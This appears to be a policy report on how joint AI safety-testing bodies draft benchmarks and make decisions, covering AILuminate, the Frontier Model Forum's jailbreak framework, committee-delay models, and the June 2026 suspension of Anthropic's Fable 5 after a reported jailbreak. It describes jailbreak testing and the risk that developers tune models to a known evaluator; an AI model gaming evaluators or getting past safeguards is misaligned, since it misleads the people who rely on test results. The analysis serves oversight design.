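MLCommons announced its AI Safety working group, later renamed the AI Risk and Reliability working group, in October 2023. The group published a trial version of the test, version 0.5, in April 2024 and launched version 1.0 that December. Smaller teams within the group, called workstreams, divided up jobs such as defining hazards, preparing prompts and judging answers. The process took about 14 months, including eight between the trial and the full version.

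Version 0.5 covered only seven of the 13 hazard categories the group had defined by then, and its developers warned against using it to judge whether a system was safe. It was useful mainly for finding faults in the benchmark. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the team producing it discovered a series of problems that could have given people a false sense of safety, and kept a list of them and the fixes it adopted. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on those problems for version 1.0. They found many more and recorded those too, even where they had no solution.

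That list is a better record than most committees leave, because it shows which faults the group found and which remained. Minutes may record only that a group discussed a draft for two hours. The list also gives the next group to build a benchmark a starting point.

Developers helped write a test that would grade their own products. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025), the paper on version 1.0 of the test, lists contributors from Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind, NASA, the research organisation RAND and the European Commission's AI Office. One of the paper's five contact addresses belongs to Nvidia. MLCommons relied mainly on secrecy rather than excluding these companies. About half of the 24,000 prompts are for practice, and the official test uses a separate hidden set. Developers also have no access to the evaluator, the group of AI models that judges the answers.

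Hiding the evaluator matters because a company could otherwise train its chatbot to score well with that particular evaluator. Version 0.5 had a more direct conflict of interest because its evaluator was Llama Guard, a publicly available safety model from Meta, whose chatbots are among the systems people would want to test. An evaluator from one developer might be more likely to pass the kinds of answer that developer's models tend to give, even if nobody intended it. Version 1.0 combined several evaluator models, which reduces the influence of any one of them.

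Secrecy does not prevent a developer from influencing the rules. Its staff could argue, perhaps correctly, that a category in which its model does badly is too vague to include, or that the line between "Good" and "Very Good" should be slightly lower. A recusal rule would keep people out of decisions that clearly affect their employer's grade. It would not work for choices that affect every company, since it would exclude all the developers from the discussion. For those choices, the group could have people without ties to a developer make the final decision and publish their reasons.

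The working group has continued to release unfinished versions. In October 2025 it released version 0.5 of a benchmark for how well models withstand jailbreaks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents the benchmark as a way to measure the gap between ordinary safety tests and hostile use. Version 0.7 followed about four months later. MLCommons (2026) listed better coverage among its next priorities, along with fully reproducible attack code so that others could check the benchmark independently. It also wants to update the categories as attacks change while keeping them stable over time. These aims conflict because each change makes the test more relevant but its results harder to compare with the previous year's.

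### Appia's specifications

The Appia Foundation says its members will write its specifications in working groups open to all of them. It has three kinds of member. Steering members take part in its top committee, general members shape the direction of all the work, and contributing members join the workstreams that concern them. The Steering Committee will decide whether Appia develops or owns certification schemes based on the specifications. Appia also plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, much as the FMF did in 2023.

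Appia's launch material does not give the number of votes needed to approve a specification. That number would normally be in its charters. Appia is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that supplies a standard legal structure for groups writing technical specifications. The Joint Development Foundation's guide for new projects describes a project charter, which covers the Steering Committee, and separate charters for the working groups. Each project fills in its own charters, so the documents of related projects show only what Appia may have chosen.

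One such charter from the Joint Development Foundation lets steering members join the Steering Committee and any working group, while general members can join only the working groups, where they can help write texts. The DevRel Foundation (2024), a Linux Foundation project for people who support software developers, sends work from a working group to a Steering Committee and includes a threshold of two-thirds of all voting members.

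Because the rule counts all members, absences make a proposal harder to pass. If Appia's 13 initial members each had a vote, a proposal would need nine votes. With four members absent, the other nine would all have to agree, and with five absent nothing could pass. A company could then block a specification by staying away, without recording an objection. If the rule counted only votes cast, six votes would be enough at a meeting of nine.

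The Alliance for OpenUSD, another related project, develops a file format for 3D scenes and provides for an intellectual property review of draft documents (AOUSD, 2026). Neither the FMF nor MLCommons has described such a review. In reviews of this kind, members check whether following the draft would require using their patents. Technical experts could otherwise approve a test that nobody can run without a licence from one member. Appia may well need a similar review, since it expects companies across several industries to use its specifications.

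Appia's membership is more varied than the FMF's, and the members will want different things. The founding members include the model developers Google and OpenAI, the insurer Armilla AI, and Nemko Digital, whose parent group tests and certifies products. Certification firms can earn more from detailed criteria that take time to check. Developers will probably prefer evidence they already collect, and insurers need evidence that helps them predict losses. Members with such different interests may find weak criteria earlier than a group of developers would. But the people harmed when AI systems fail are not yet well represented. Nemko says the work of the coming months will shape AI conformity for years. An advisory board that starts after the main drafts are finished would have much less influence.

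Meeting the specifications will not by itself mean that a company has complied with the law, since Appia calls conformity "a technical result, not a legal status". OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents reusable evidence as a benefit of the project, but reuse can also spread mistakes. If a weak criterion lets a faulty model through, every company that builds on the model may rely on the same faulty evidence. Appia would therefore have good reason to try each specification on a few real systems, with at least two assessors working separately, before the Steering Committee votes.

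### How the three routes compare

| | FMF jailbreak framework | AILuminate | Appia specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Draft by member experts, expert review, version 1.0, public comment, further testing | Working group with workstreams, public trial version, full version, later updates | Working groups, Steering Committee, planned advisory board; full approval route not public |
| Blocking points | Member companies before release, though the voting rule is not public; each developer at adoption | The working group and MLCommons before release; each developer when it decides whether to use the results | Probably the working group and Steering Committee; the votes needed are not public |
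| Elapsed time | A little over four months from Anthropic's announcement to version 1.0; nearly six to the end of comments | About six months to the trial version and 14 to version 1.0 | Launched in June 2026, with drafting under way |
| Binding effect | None; each member chooses its response | None; a grade may influence customers | No legal force; customers may demand conformity in contracts |

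The FMF's shorter time may be due to an easier task rather than faster work. It produced a scoring method and probably had Anthropic's draft to build on, while MLCommons had to prepare thousands of prompts and a system for judging the answers. The version numbers can also mislead. MLCommons called its unfinished benchmark 0.5, while the FMF called its framework 1.0, although it describes the framework as preliminary and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on it during the comment period. A company that sees "1.0" in a contract or news report could easily mistake it for a finished standard.

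### Which reviews catch errors

A second review is most useful when the reviewers have information or skills that the first group lacked. Suppose a working group misses 30% of the errors in a draft. If a second group also misses 30%, but does so independently of the first, only 9% of the errors remain after both reviews. If the second group misses exactly the same errors as the first, 30% remain. Real committees fall somewhere in between. Experts from six AI companies who read the same papers and face the same deadlines are probably closer to the second case.

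Trials have the best evidence behind them, because MLCommons found real faults while building version 0.5. That evidence is limited. No joint testing body has published a count of the errors each layer caught, and a careful committee might have found some of those faults by reading. But nobody can tell by reading a scoring rule whether two assessors will apply it the same way. To find out, the assessors have to score the same cases separately and compare the results.

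Internal reviews by member companies are worth having when they draw on private knowledge. A company may know that attackers have already tried something the draft treats as unlikely, or that a proposed question would reveal too much. Its lawyers can check whether competition law limits what the group may discuss. If each company instead asks another general safety expert to reread the draft, the later reviews will mostly repeat the first.

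A steering committee or board can usefully ask whether the test covers the right danger, whether the body can afford to maintain it, and whether the working group ignored a serious objection. To answer the last question, its members need a record of the objections, because a clean final draft leaves them out. They are rarely the best people to look for technical errors. If they reopen the wording of individual questions, they add another technical review by people who probably know less about the subject than the drafters.

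Public comment can bring in people whose interests differ from the members', such as security researchers who find jailbreaks and the hospitals or utilities that attackers might target. They need enough detail to comment usefully, so the FMF could publish harmless, already fixed examples with its assessors' scores. Commenters could then score the examples themselves and point out where they disagree.

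## Why committee layers and voting rules cause delay

Each extra review of a shared test takes time, most of which may be spent waiting. If a board meets every three months, a draft that takes a morning to read can wait weeks for the next meeting. Rejections add more time, and they are more likely when a single member can block approval.

### A model of committee delay

Suppose a draft has to pass through several layers, such as a working group, a steering committee and a governing board. The people in one layer work on the draft for w weeks and then take it to a meeting. If meetings are m weeks apart and the draft is equally likely to be ready at any time between two of them, it waits m/2 weeks on average. One attempt to pass a layer therefore takes w + m/2 weeks on average.

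The meeting approves the draft with probability p. If it doesn't, the same layer revises the draft and tries again, which takes as long as the first attempt. A layer needs 1/p attempts on average, so one with an even chance of approving a draft needs two. The average time in a layer is:

(w + m/2) / p

When the layers work one after another, their times add up. The table applies the formula to three layers, using invented numbers.

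| Layer | Working time in weeks (w) | Weeks between meetings (m) | Chance of approval (p) | Average weeks in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Steering committee | 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Governing board | 1 | 13 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Total | | | | 20.3 |

The board does the least work but causes the longest delay. A draft that passes every meeting at the first attempt takes 16.5 weeks on average. People work on it for six of those weeks, and it spends the rest waiting for meetings. Rejections add almost four weeks to the average. If the board delegated its approval to the steering committee, the average would fall from about 20 weeks to about 12.

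Other remedies would save less time than delegation. If the board met every four weeks instead of every 13, the total would fall to about 15 weeks. Doubling the speed of the work in all three layers would bring it down to about 16, and would probably require more experts, who are hard to find. A board that delegates can still influence the work by choosing the subject, setting the budget and telling the steering committee which kinds of draft to send up.

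Real committees can take longer than the formula's estimate. With the same numbers, the average would be about 25 weeks if every rejection sent the draft back to the working group. Committees can also be faster if some layers work at the same time, for instance with lawyers checking a draft for confidential information while the working group is still testing the scoring. Times for individual drafts would also vary widely around the average. About half of all drafts would pass all three meetings at the first attempt, but a draft that the board rejected once would normally wait another 13 weeks.

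### How a unanimity rule lowers the chance of approval

The chance of approval depends partly on the voting rule. Under a consensus rule, every member has to let the draft through. If each of n members does so independently with probability q, the chance of approval is q^n.

Even very agreeable members can then block many drafts. If each member accepts 95% of drafts, six members will all accept a draft 74% of the time, but twenty will do so only 36% of the time. In the example above, a steering committee of six would take about five and a half weeks on average, and a committee of twenty about eleven. Under a two-thirds rule, the same twenty members would reject a draft less than once in 10,000 votes.

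Members' objections are often not independent, meaning that one member's objection makes another's more or less likely. For example, if all the members' lawyers have the same worry about competition law, they will tend to object to the same drafts. In the extreme case, where all members object together or not at all, the chance of approval is 95% however many members there are.

Rivalry has the opposite effect, because a change that satisfies one company may lead another to object. If each member accepts 95% of drafts and no two members ever object to the same one, six members will all agree 70% of the time and twenty will never all agree. Depending on how much their objections overlap, six members could agree on between 70% and 95% of drafts, and twenty on anywhere from none to 95%. The chance of agreement therefore depends much more on whether members' interests conflict in a large committee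 than in a small one.

The formula for delay has a similar weakness, because it gives a revised draft the same chance of approval as the first. That is reasonable if a member has found a mistake that the drafters can fix. But if a company objects because the test would make its product look bad, better wording will not help much. The other members then have to offer the company something, overrule it or wait for it to give in.

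### Why companies hold out

Economists have studied this problem mainly in committees that set compatibility standards, the rules that let different companies' products work together. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of agreeing on a standard. Companies can talk in a committee before they commit to a design, or one company can commit first in the market and hope the others follow. In the paper's model, the committee is slower but more likely to end with everyone using the same standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the delay.

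Farrell and Saloner found that a mixture, in which companies could negotiate but also go ahead alone, did better still because the threat of acting alone improved the committee's results. Anthropic's early draft of a jailbreak scale may have worked a little like this, since it showed the other companies that a scale would exist with or without them.

A later paper, *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009; final version 2012), explains why the committee is slow by modeling consensus as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up. Two companies each have a proposal, and each knows only the quality of its own. They cannot pay each other or combine their proposals. Both would rather accept either proposal than have no standard, but the winner's share of the benefit, W, is larger than the loser's, L.

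Farrell and Simcoe measure each company's vested interest as v = (W − L)/L, where W is the winner's gain and L is the loser's. If the winner gains twice as much as the loser, v is 1. A company with a weak proposal has less to gain by winning, so it gives up sooner. The better proposal therefore wins, but after a delay proportional to v, so there is no delay if the winner and loser gain the same amount.

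If a proposal's quality, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the model implies that a company holds out for a time of (v/r) × ln(1/(1 − x²)), where r is the rate at which the benefit loses value over time. A company with a proposal of quality 0.9 holds out almost six times as long as one with a proposal of quality 0.5. The delay is therefore longest when both proposals are good, even though the choice between them matters least in that case.

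A neutral member can help even without knowing which proposal is better. In the model, this member waits for the weakest proposals to drop out and then picks one of the rest at random. If v is 1 and quality is spread evenly as before, the best time to step in is when proposals in the bottom third would have dropped out. This is a good argument for giving independent directors a tie-breaking vote, because they could save time even if they knew less about the subject than the companies.

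The model fits safety tests less well because a company that expects a bad score may prefer no test to any of the proposals, and can then hold out indefinitely. The proposal that survives may therefore be the one that threatens no company, rather than the best one. Small firms are also often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a war of attrition may favour the large firms' proposals.

Formal standards bodies have some protection against a lone objector. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) considers a draft to have consensus if no major interest group keeps opposing it on a point of substance. ISO can also approve a draft standard with a two-thirds majority after trying to resolve the negative votes. These bodies can still be extremely slow. Farrell and Simcoe cite the International Electrotechnical Commission's 1991 annual report, which gave an average development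 time of 87 months. By 1999, the commission was completing a fifth of its standards in under three years, which it presented as an improvement.

### Evidence from internet standards

The best measurements of how commercial conflict slows a committee come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet. It began in 1986 as a small group of mostly academic and government researchers. As the internet became commercial, the share of participants sent by companies grew from roughly half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

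In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days, or just over two years. He also measured the percentage of organisations on each group's mailing list that had commercial internet addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

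Companies may be drawn to harder subjects, so a simple comparison of more and less commercial groups could mislead. Simcoe therefore also examined the IETF's informational and experimental papers, which go through the same process as its standards but do not receive its endorsement. Companies have little reason to fight over these papers. If a commercial group is slow only because its subject is difficult, its informational papers should be slow as well. Extra delay that affects only the standards is more likely to come from conflict over who benefits.

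Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other papers. Commercial participation in the groups rose by about 30 points over the period, which adds up to almost eight months. Other versions of this comparison gave estimates of 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. When Simcoe examined the standards alone, the estimate fell to 4.2 days per point, or about four months in total, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

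The effect was largest for the software closest to users, such as applications, where companies were still inventing products and a standard could hurt a design they already sold. It was much weaker for the older, more settled parts of the network. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took several months longer in most versions of the analysis, though some of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. Simcoe suggests that these authors had fewer concessions to offer, since they usually worked on one or two standards and could not trade favours between committees. Independent members of an AI testing body might have the same difficulty.

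The IETF asks for "rough consensus" rather than unanimity. A group reaches it when its chair judges that well over half of the active participants are in support. Dropping a unanimity requirement would therefore not be enough to prevent long delays in an AI testing body.

The 7.8-day figure does not apply directly to AI. The members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are all companies, so its "suit" share cannot rise. Companies also need their internet products to be compatible to reach customers, while an AI developer that dislikes a shared test can keep using its own. Simcoe's comparison of the two kinds of document is more useful. It suggests that an AI body will publish advice fairly quickly but slow down once its approval affects sales or releases. The FMF finished its jailbreak framework in a little over four months, which fits this pattern, but this is only one case and the framework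 is not binding.

To reduce conflict, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) suggest in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that committees start early, before companies have committed to rival designs. For an AI test, this could mean fixing the scoring method before any member knows how its next model will perform. However, companies may contribute little this early unless they see a commercial reason to. Committees can also agree on part of a standard and leave the rest open, or put competing interests in separate groups.

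### Delays to Europe's AI standards

The clearest example of delay in AI comes from the European Union. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems and relies on technical standards to explain how companies can meet them. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the job of writing these standards to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in 2021.

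The committee originally expected to finish the standards by August 2025. In April of that year, Euronews (2025) reported that the work would extend into 2026 because the drafts still had to go through editing, an assessment by the European Commission, consultations and votes. By October, the target for the key standards was the last quarter of 2026, at least 14 months after the original date. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, so under this schedule companies would have to follow them before the standards were ready.

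A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives several reasons for the delay. The standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, and it takes time to include many different groups and reach consensus. Interest in the committee also brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard. In the model, difficult work increases w, wider disagreement reduces p, and inexperienced drafters may do both.

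In autumn 2025, the organisations' technical boards tried to speed up the work. On 30 September, they postponed new projects that were not part of the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later, they adopted what CEN and CENELEC (2025) called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public consultation, known as the Enquiry, could skip the final vote.

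Several members of the committee objected. According to the law firm CMS, they warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) also notes opposition from several key people involved. The concern about fairness predated the fast track, as a complainant in a case before the European Ombudsman had already questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and the diversity of its experts.

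Skipping the final vote seems the safer of the two measures, because it applies only after a successful Enquiry in which every national member can take part. However, the committee will leave comments from the Enquiry for the next version, so it could publish a standard with a mistake that someone has already pointed out. The small drafting group is probably riskier. The wider working groups can still comment on its drafts, but by then the group has chosen the structure and wording, and critics have to argue for changes under a tight deadline.

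JTC 21 differs greatly from a body run by AI developers. Its plenary meeting in May 2025 drew more than 300 experts from 24 countries, and over 1,000 more people worked through national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). JTC 21's participants include small businesses, academics and campaign groups. Its standards support a law and cover high-risk AI in general, while the FMF's six companies write voluntary guidance on a few severe dangers. A small body run by developers should be able to move much faster, but it could face similar delays if it admitted many more groups or if governments began to rely on its tests.

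### What 20 weeks means for AI

AI models can improve considerably in twenty weeks, while a committee is still discussing how to test them. METR, the evaluation non-profit, tracks this improvement using a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

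Twenty weeks is about 4.6 months, or 1.28 doublings, so the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.4. If the best models could handle ten-hour tasks when the working group started, their successors would be able to handle 24-hour tasks when the board approved the test, or 17-hour tasks with the 12-week process. The drafters therefore need to write questions for the models that will exist when the test comes into use, or the test could be too easy before anyone runs it.

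The growth rate seems fairly reliable for METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, varied the assumptions about how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That would put growth over 20 weeks between 2.2-fold and 2.7-fold. The time horizons themselves were much less certain.

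It is harder to know how well METR's tasks represent ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress is much slower inside AI companies, where tasks are messier. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths more than 30 times as long. Change inside those companies has still been quick. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

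METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so a committee cannot use the 3.6-month figure to predict how fast a virology test will go out of date. The figure is a better guide for a cyberattack test, which depends heavily on programming skill. A rule about who may see test results hardly goes out of date when models improve, so a committee can take longer to decide on it.

Better models might eventually speed up the drafting, but current models do not seem ready to write the tests themselves. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even if models could halve the working time, the hypothetical committee would still take about 16 weeks, because it would have to wait for the next board meeting.

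### When a slower process is better

An extra review can be worth the wait if it catches serious mistakes. Suppose the board in the example takes 8.3 weeks and finds a serious fault in one draft out of ten, and that each fault would otherwise mislead developers for a year. The review then prevents an average of 5.2 weeks of misleading results per draft, but leaves developers without a test for 8.3 weeks. If a misleading test does as much harm as having none, the delay does more harm than the review prevents. But a misleading test may well do more harm, because a developer that trusts it could relax its safeguards. If it is twice as harmful, the review is worthwhile.

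A committee can often avoid this choice by releasing a clearly labelled trial version while the review continues, as MLCommons did with AILuminate. Developers can start using the test and reporting faults, as long as nobody treats a good score as proof of safety. Trial versions work less well for tests with secret questions and for thresholds that would stop a release, because a company cannot easily recover the sales it loses to a mistake.

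A slower process can also make a decision more legitimate. Unions, small companies and campaign groups need time to read a technical draft, consult their members and reply. If a body saves time by leaving them out, people affected by AI will have good reason to distrust the result. But every extra round of meetings favours those who can afford to keep attending. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium or large company spends $50,000 a year to take part in a single standards body, and in 2003 Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150. A fixed comment period, with money for groups that need it, would include more people than another six months of committee work.

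The strongest argument for accepting delay is that no existing joint testing body can force a developer to use its tests. Most accredited standards bodies require a large majority and a formal answer to good-faith objections. According to Farrell and Simcoe's 2011 survey, meeting these requirements can show outsiders that members intend to adopt the standard. The survey also describes evidence that a standards body's endorsement encourages others to use a technology. Other inventors cited patents more often after a standards body endorsed the technology they covered.

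Suppose the FMF could approve a test in 12 weeks by overruling two of its six member companies, or in 20 weeks by persuading them. If the two would refuse to run the test unless persuaded, overruling them would leave governments and customers unable to compare all six companies' models. The extra eight weeks would then be worthwhile, provided that the two companies say what changes to the test they would accept. If they can't name any, they probably don't want the test at all, and the other four might as well start using it.

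## Decisions that cannot wait for a full committee

A committee that needs 12 weeks to approve a test is little help when someone finds a fault in a model already on sale. In June 2026, an order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide about a day after the US government received a private warning about the model. Company executives, cabinet members and White House officials were involved that day, but apparently no joint testing body was.

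### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on Tuesday 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about a jailbreak that its own researchers had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

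There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. David Sacks, who advises the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly (Fortune, 2026).

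The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the two models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but this kind of letter does not require their formal approval. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call. He cited the government's own assessment of the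 risks, which he described as a job for CAISI, the department's testing unit.

The controls lasted 18 days. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable's users regained access on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists later thought well of the safeguards that were in place when it acted.

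### What a severity scale could have changed

This jailbreak would probably have rated low on the severity scale the FMF published in November, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right. In those tests, even the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5 could match Fable's demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted.

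But Anthropic had already made this argument to officials on the Friday, and they did not accept it. A company is not a convincing judge when its own product is under threat. A neutral body could have checked the claim quickly, since Anthropic had finished a comparison with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by that evening. The body would have needed the scale, Amazon's report, access to the models and an expert on duty.

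Even a low rating from a neutral body might not have prevented the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that officials already distrusted Anthropic because it had given more organisations access to its Mythos models. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's launch. A rating for one jailbreak would not have settled either matter. TechCentral also points out that a standards body would leave the government's export-control powers intact.

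A scale could more plausibly have shortened the 18 days. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have negotiated which ratings were low enough for the model to return.

It would have helped OpenAI much less, because its case involved no reported jailbreak. Two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked the company to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

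The government's role is slightly unclear. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes officials approving each participant, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* mentions only that the company shared the participants' names with the government. The White House made a request rather than an order, but it came two weeks after the Fable shutdown, which gave OpenAI good reason to agree.

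OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and still did not expect such a tight limit. The company had not learned from this early access which test results would lead to which restrictions. A joint body could propose a rule in advance, for example that a model with a certain score on a cyberattack test goes to selected defenders two weeks before its public launch. The government might ignore the rule, but it would at least have a starting point other than a list of 20 names.

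### The FMF's information-sharing agreement

Amazon and Anthropic already had a private channel for warnings like the one in June. Both had signed the FMF's information-sharing agreement of March 2025, which lists jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities that members may share. It also covers dangerous capabilities and threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) do not seem to be required to share anything. The FMF calls its information-sharing agreement voluntary, and its public descriptions give no deadline for passing on a warning. For now, information goes only to the six member companies, though the FMF plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety or security,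 such as improving safeguards and designing evaluations. This restriction matters because a company will hesitate to describe a weakness if a rival can use the description to build a better product. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the agreement's full text is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the FMF enforces it.

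Some evidence suggests that members use the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The FMF later said that these exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has not said how many warnings members sent or how long the warnings took to arrive.

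Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) is the most specific outside report. It says the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect competitors who copy a model by training their own on its answers. All three lose money to copying, so they had a clear reason to cooperate. They have less to gain from warning a rival about a flaw that only the rival has, so that would be a harder test of the agreement.

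Legal uncertainty may also slow members down. A week before Jassy's call, the FMF's executive director told a House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

In June, though, the warning reached the right company, because Amazon told Anthropic directly. But nobody outside Anthropic then had the job of judging how serious the problem was and recommending what to do. A month earlier, in the brief that lists the permitted uses, the FMF had described incident response as separate work, led mainly by the affected developer. It had also warned that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them.

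### Ways to act within hours

A joint body cannot withdraw a company's model unless the company has given it that power by contract. It could still make several urgent decisions itself, such as sending members an alert, giving a jailbreak a provisional rating or suspending a test after its secret questions leak. The Frontier Model Forum does not mention emergency powers in the public description of its governance.

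The simplest arrangement is for the board to authorise one officer in advance to make a short list of decisions alone. The officer may raise a false alarm, or may stay silent for fear of upsetting the companies that fund the testing body. The board can correct false alarms by making every emergency decision expire after, say, 72 hours unless the board votes to renew it. A mistaken recommendation to withdraw a model would then interrupt service for three days, compared with 18 for Fable. Silence is harder to correct because the board has no decision to review. Members and outside researchers therefore need a way to take a request the officer has refused straight to the board.

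Another method is to let a decision take effect unless members object. An alert could go out 12 hours after staff draft it unless two members object in writing, so a member that does not respond cannot delay it. If each of six members independently objects to 5% of alerts, a single-objection rule would stop about 26% of them and a two-objection rule about 3%. The main risk is that a bad alert goes out on a Friday night because nobody has read it. Any member that spots the mistake later should be able to demand an immediate correction. An objection should also send the alert to a small panel for a decision within a day, so that a company cannot use an objection as a veto.

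That panel could consist of three experts on call, any two of whom can decide. If each has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, at least two will answer 97% of the time. If a decision instead required answers from six company representatives, each with the same 90% chance, all six would answer within the hour only 53% of the time.

The panel's weakness is conflict of interest. In June, Anthropic was the accused company, Amazon was both its accuser and its investor, and the other four FMF members all had competing products. A panel of member companies' staff would have had nobody neutral on it. Most of the panel's experts should therefore come from outside the member companies, and the board's independent directors, if it has any, should be able to overturn the panel's decisions.

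Such a panel would be fairly expensive. Anthropic is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Keeping one person at a desk at all hours takes at least five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. A small body could instead pay experts to be on call, as hospitals do, and rely on the companies to screen incoming reports.

People who did not make the urgent decision should review it afterwards. They need to establish what the decision-makers knew at the time, whether the decision-makers followed the rules and whether the triggers need changing. If reviewers use hindsight to punish an officer for a reasonable false alarm, the next officer will wait too long. To guard against this, the board can ask the officer for a written reply before it accepts the findings, and publish the reply with them. Kessler's appearance before Congress, about five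 weeks after the Fable order, was a weak substitute for such a review. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

### Coordinated pausing

Some dangers may call for several companies to stop work at once. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
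2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put suitable safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In another, developers agree on the conditions under which they will all pause. In a third, a single auditor tests the models, and every participating developer agrees to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires developers to run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

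The weak point in all four is that someone has to declare that a model has failed. Test results often leave room for argument, as Anthropic's judgments about biological weapons show. In the voluntary version, a developer has to report its own model and stop work first, without knowing whether its rivals will follow. A collective agreement makes the rivals' response more certain, but the developer still sees the results before anyone else and can argue that they fall short of a failure. Rivals can't be relied on to declare a failure fairly either, since a pause would help a company that has fallen behind and hurt the leader.

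An auditor is probably the best choice because it has no model to sell, but only if the developers cannot dismiss it or cut off its access. Even then, a single false alarm could stop work at every company. A government can order a pause over a company's objections, but the Fable case suggests how that can go wrong. When Anthropic switched the models off, it said that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

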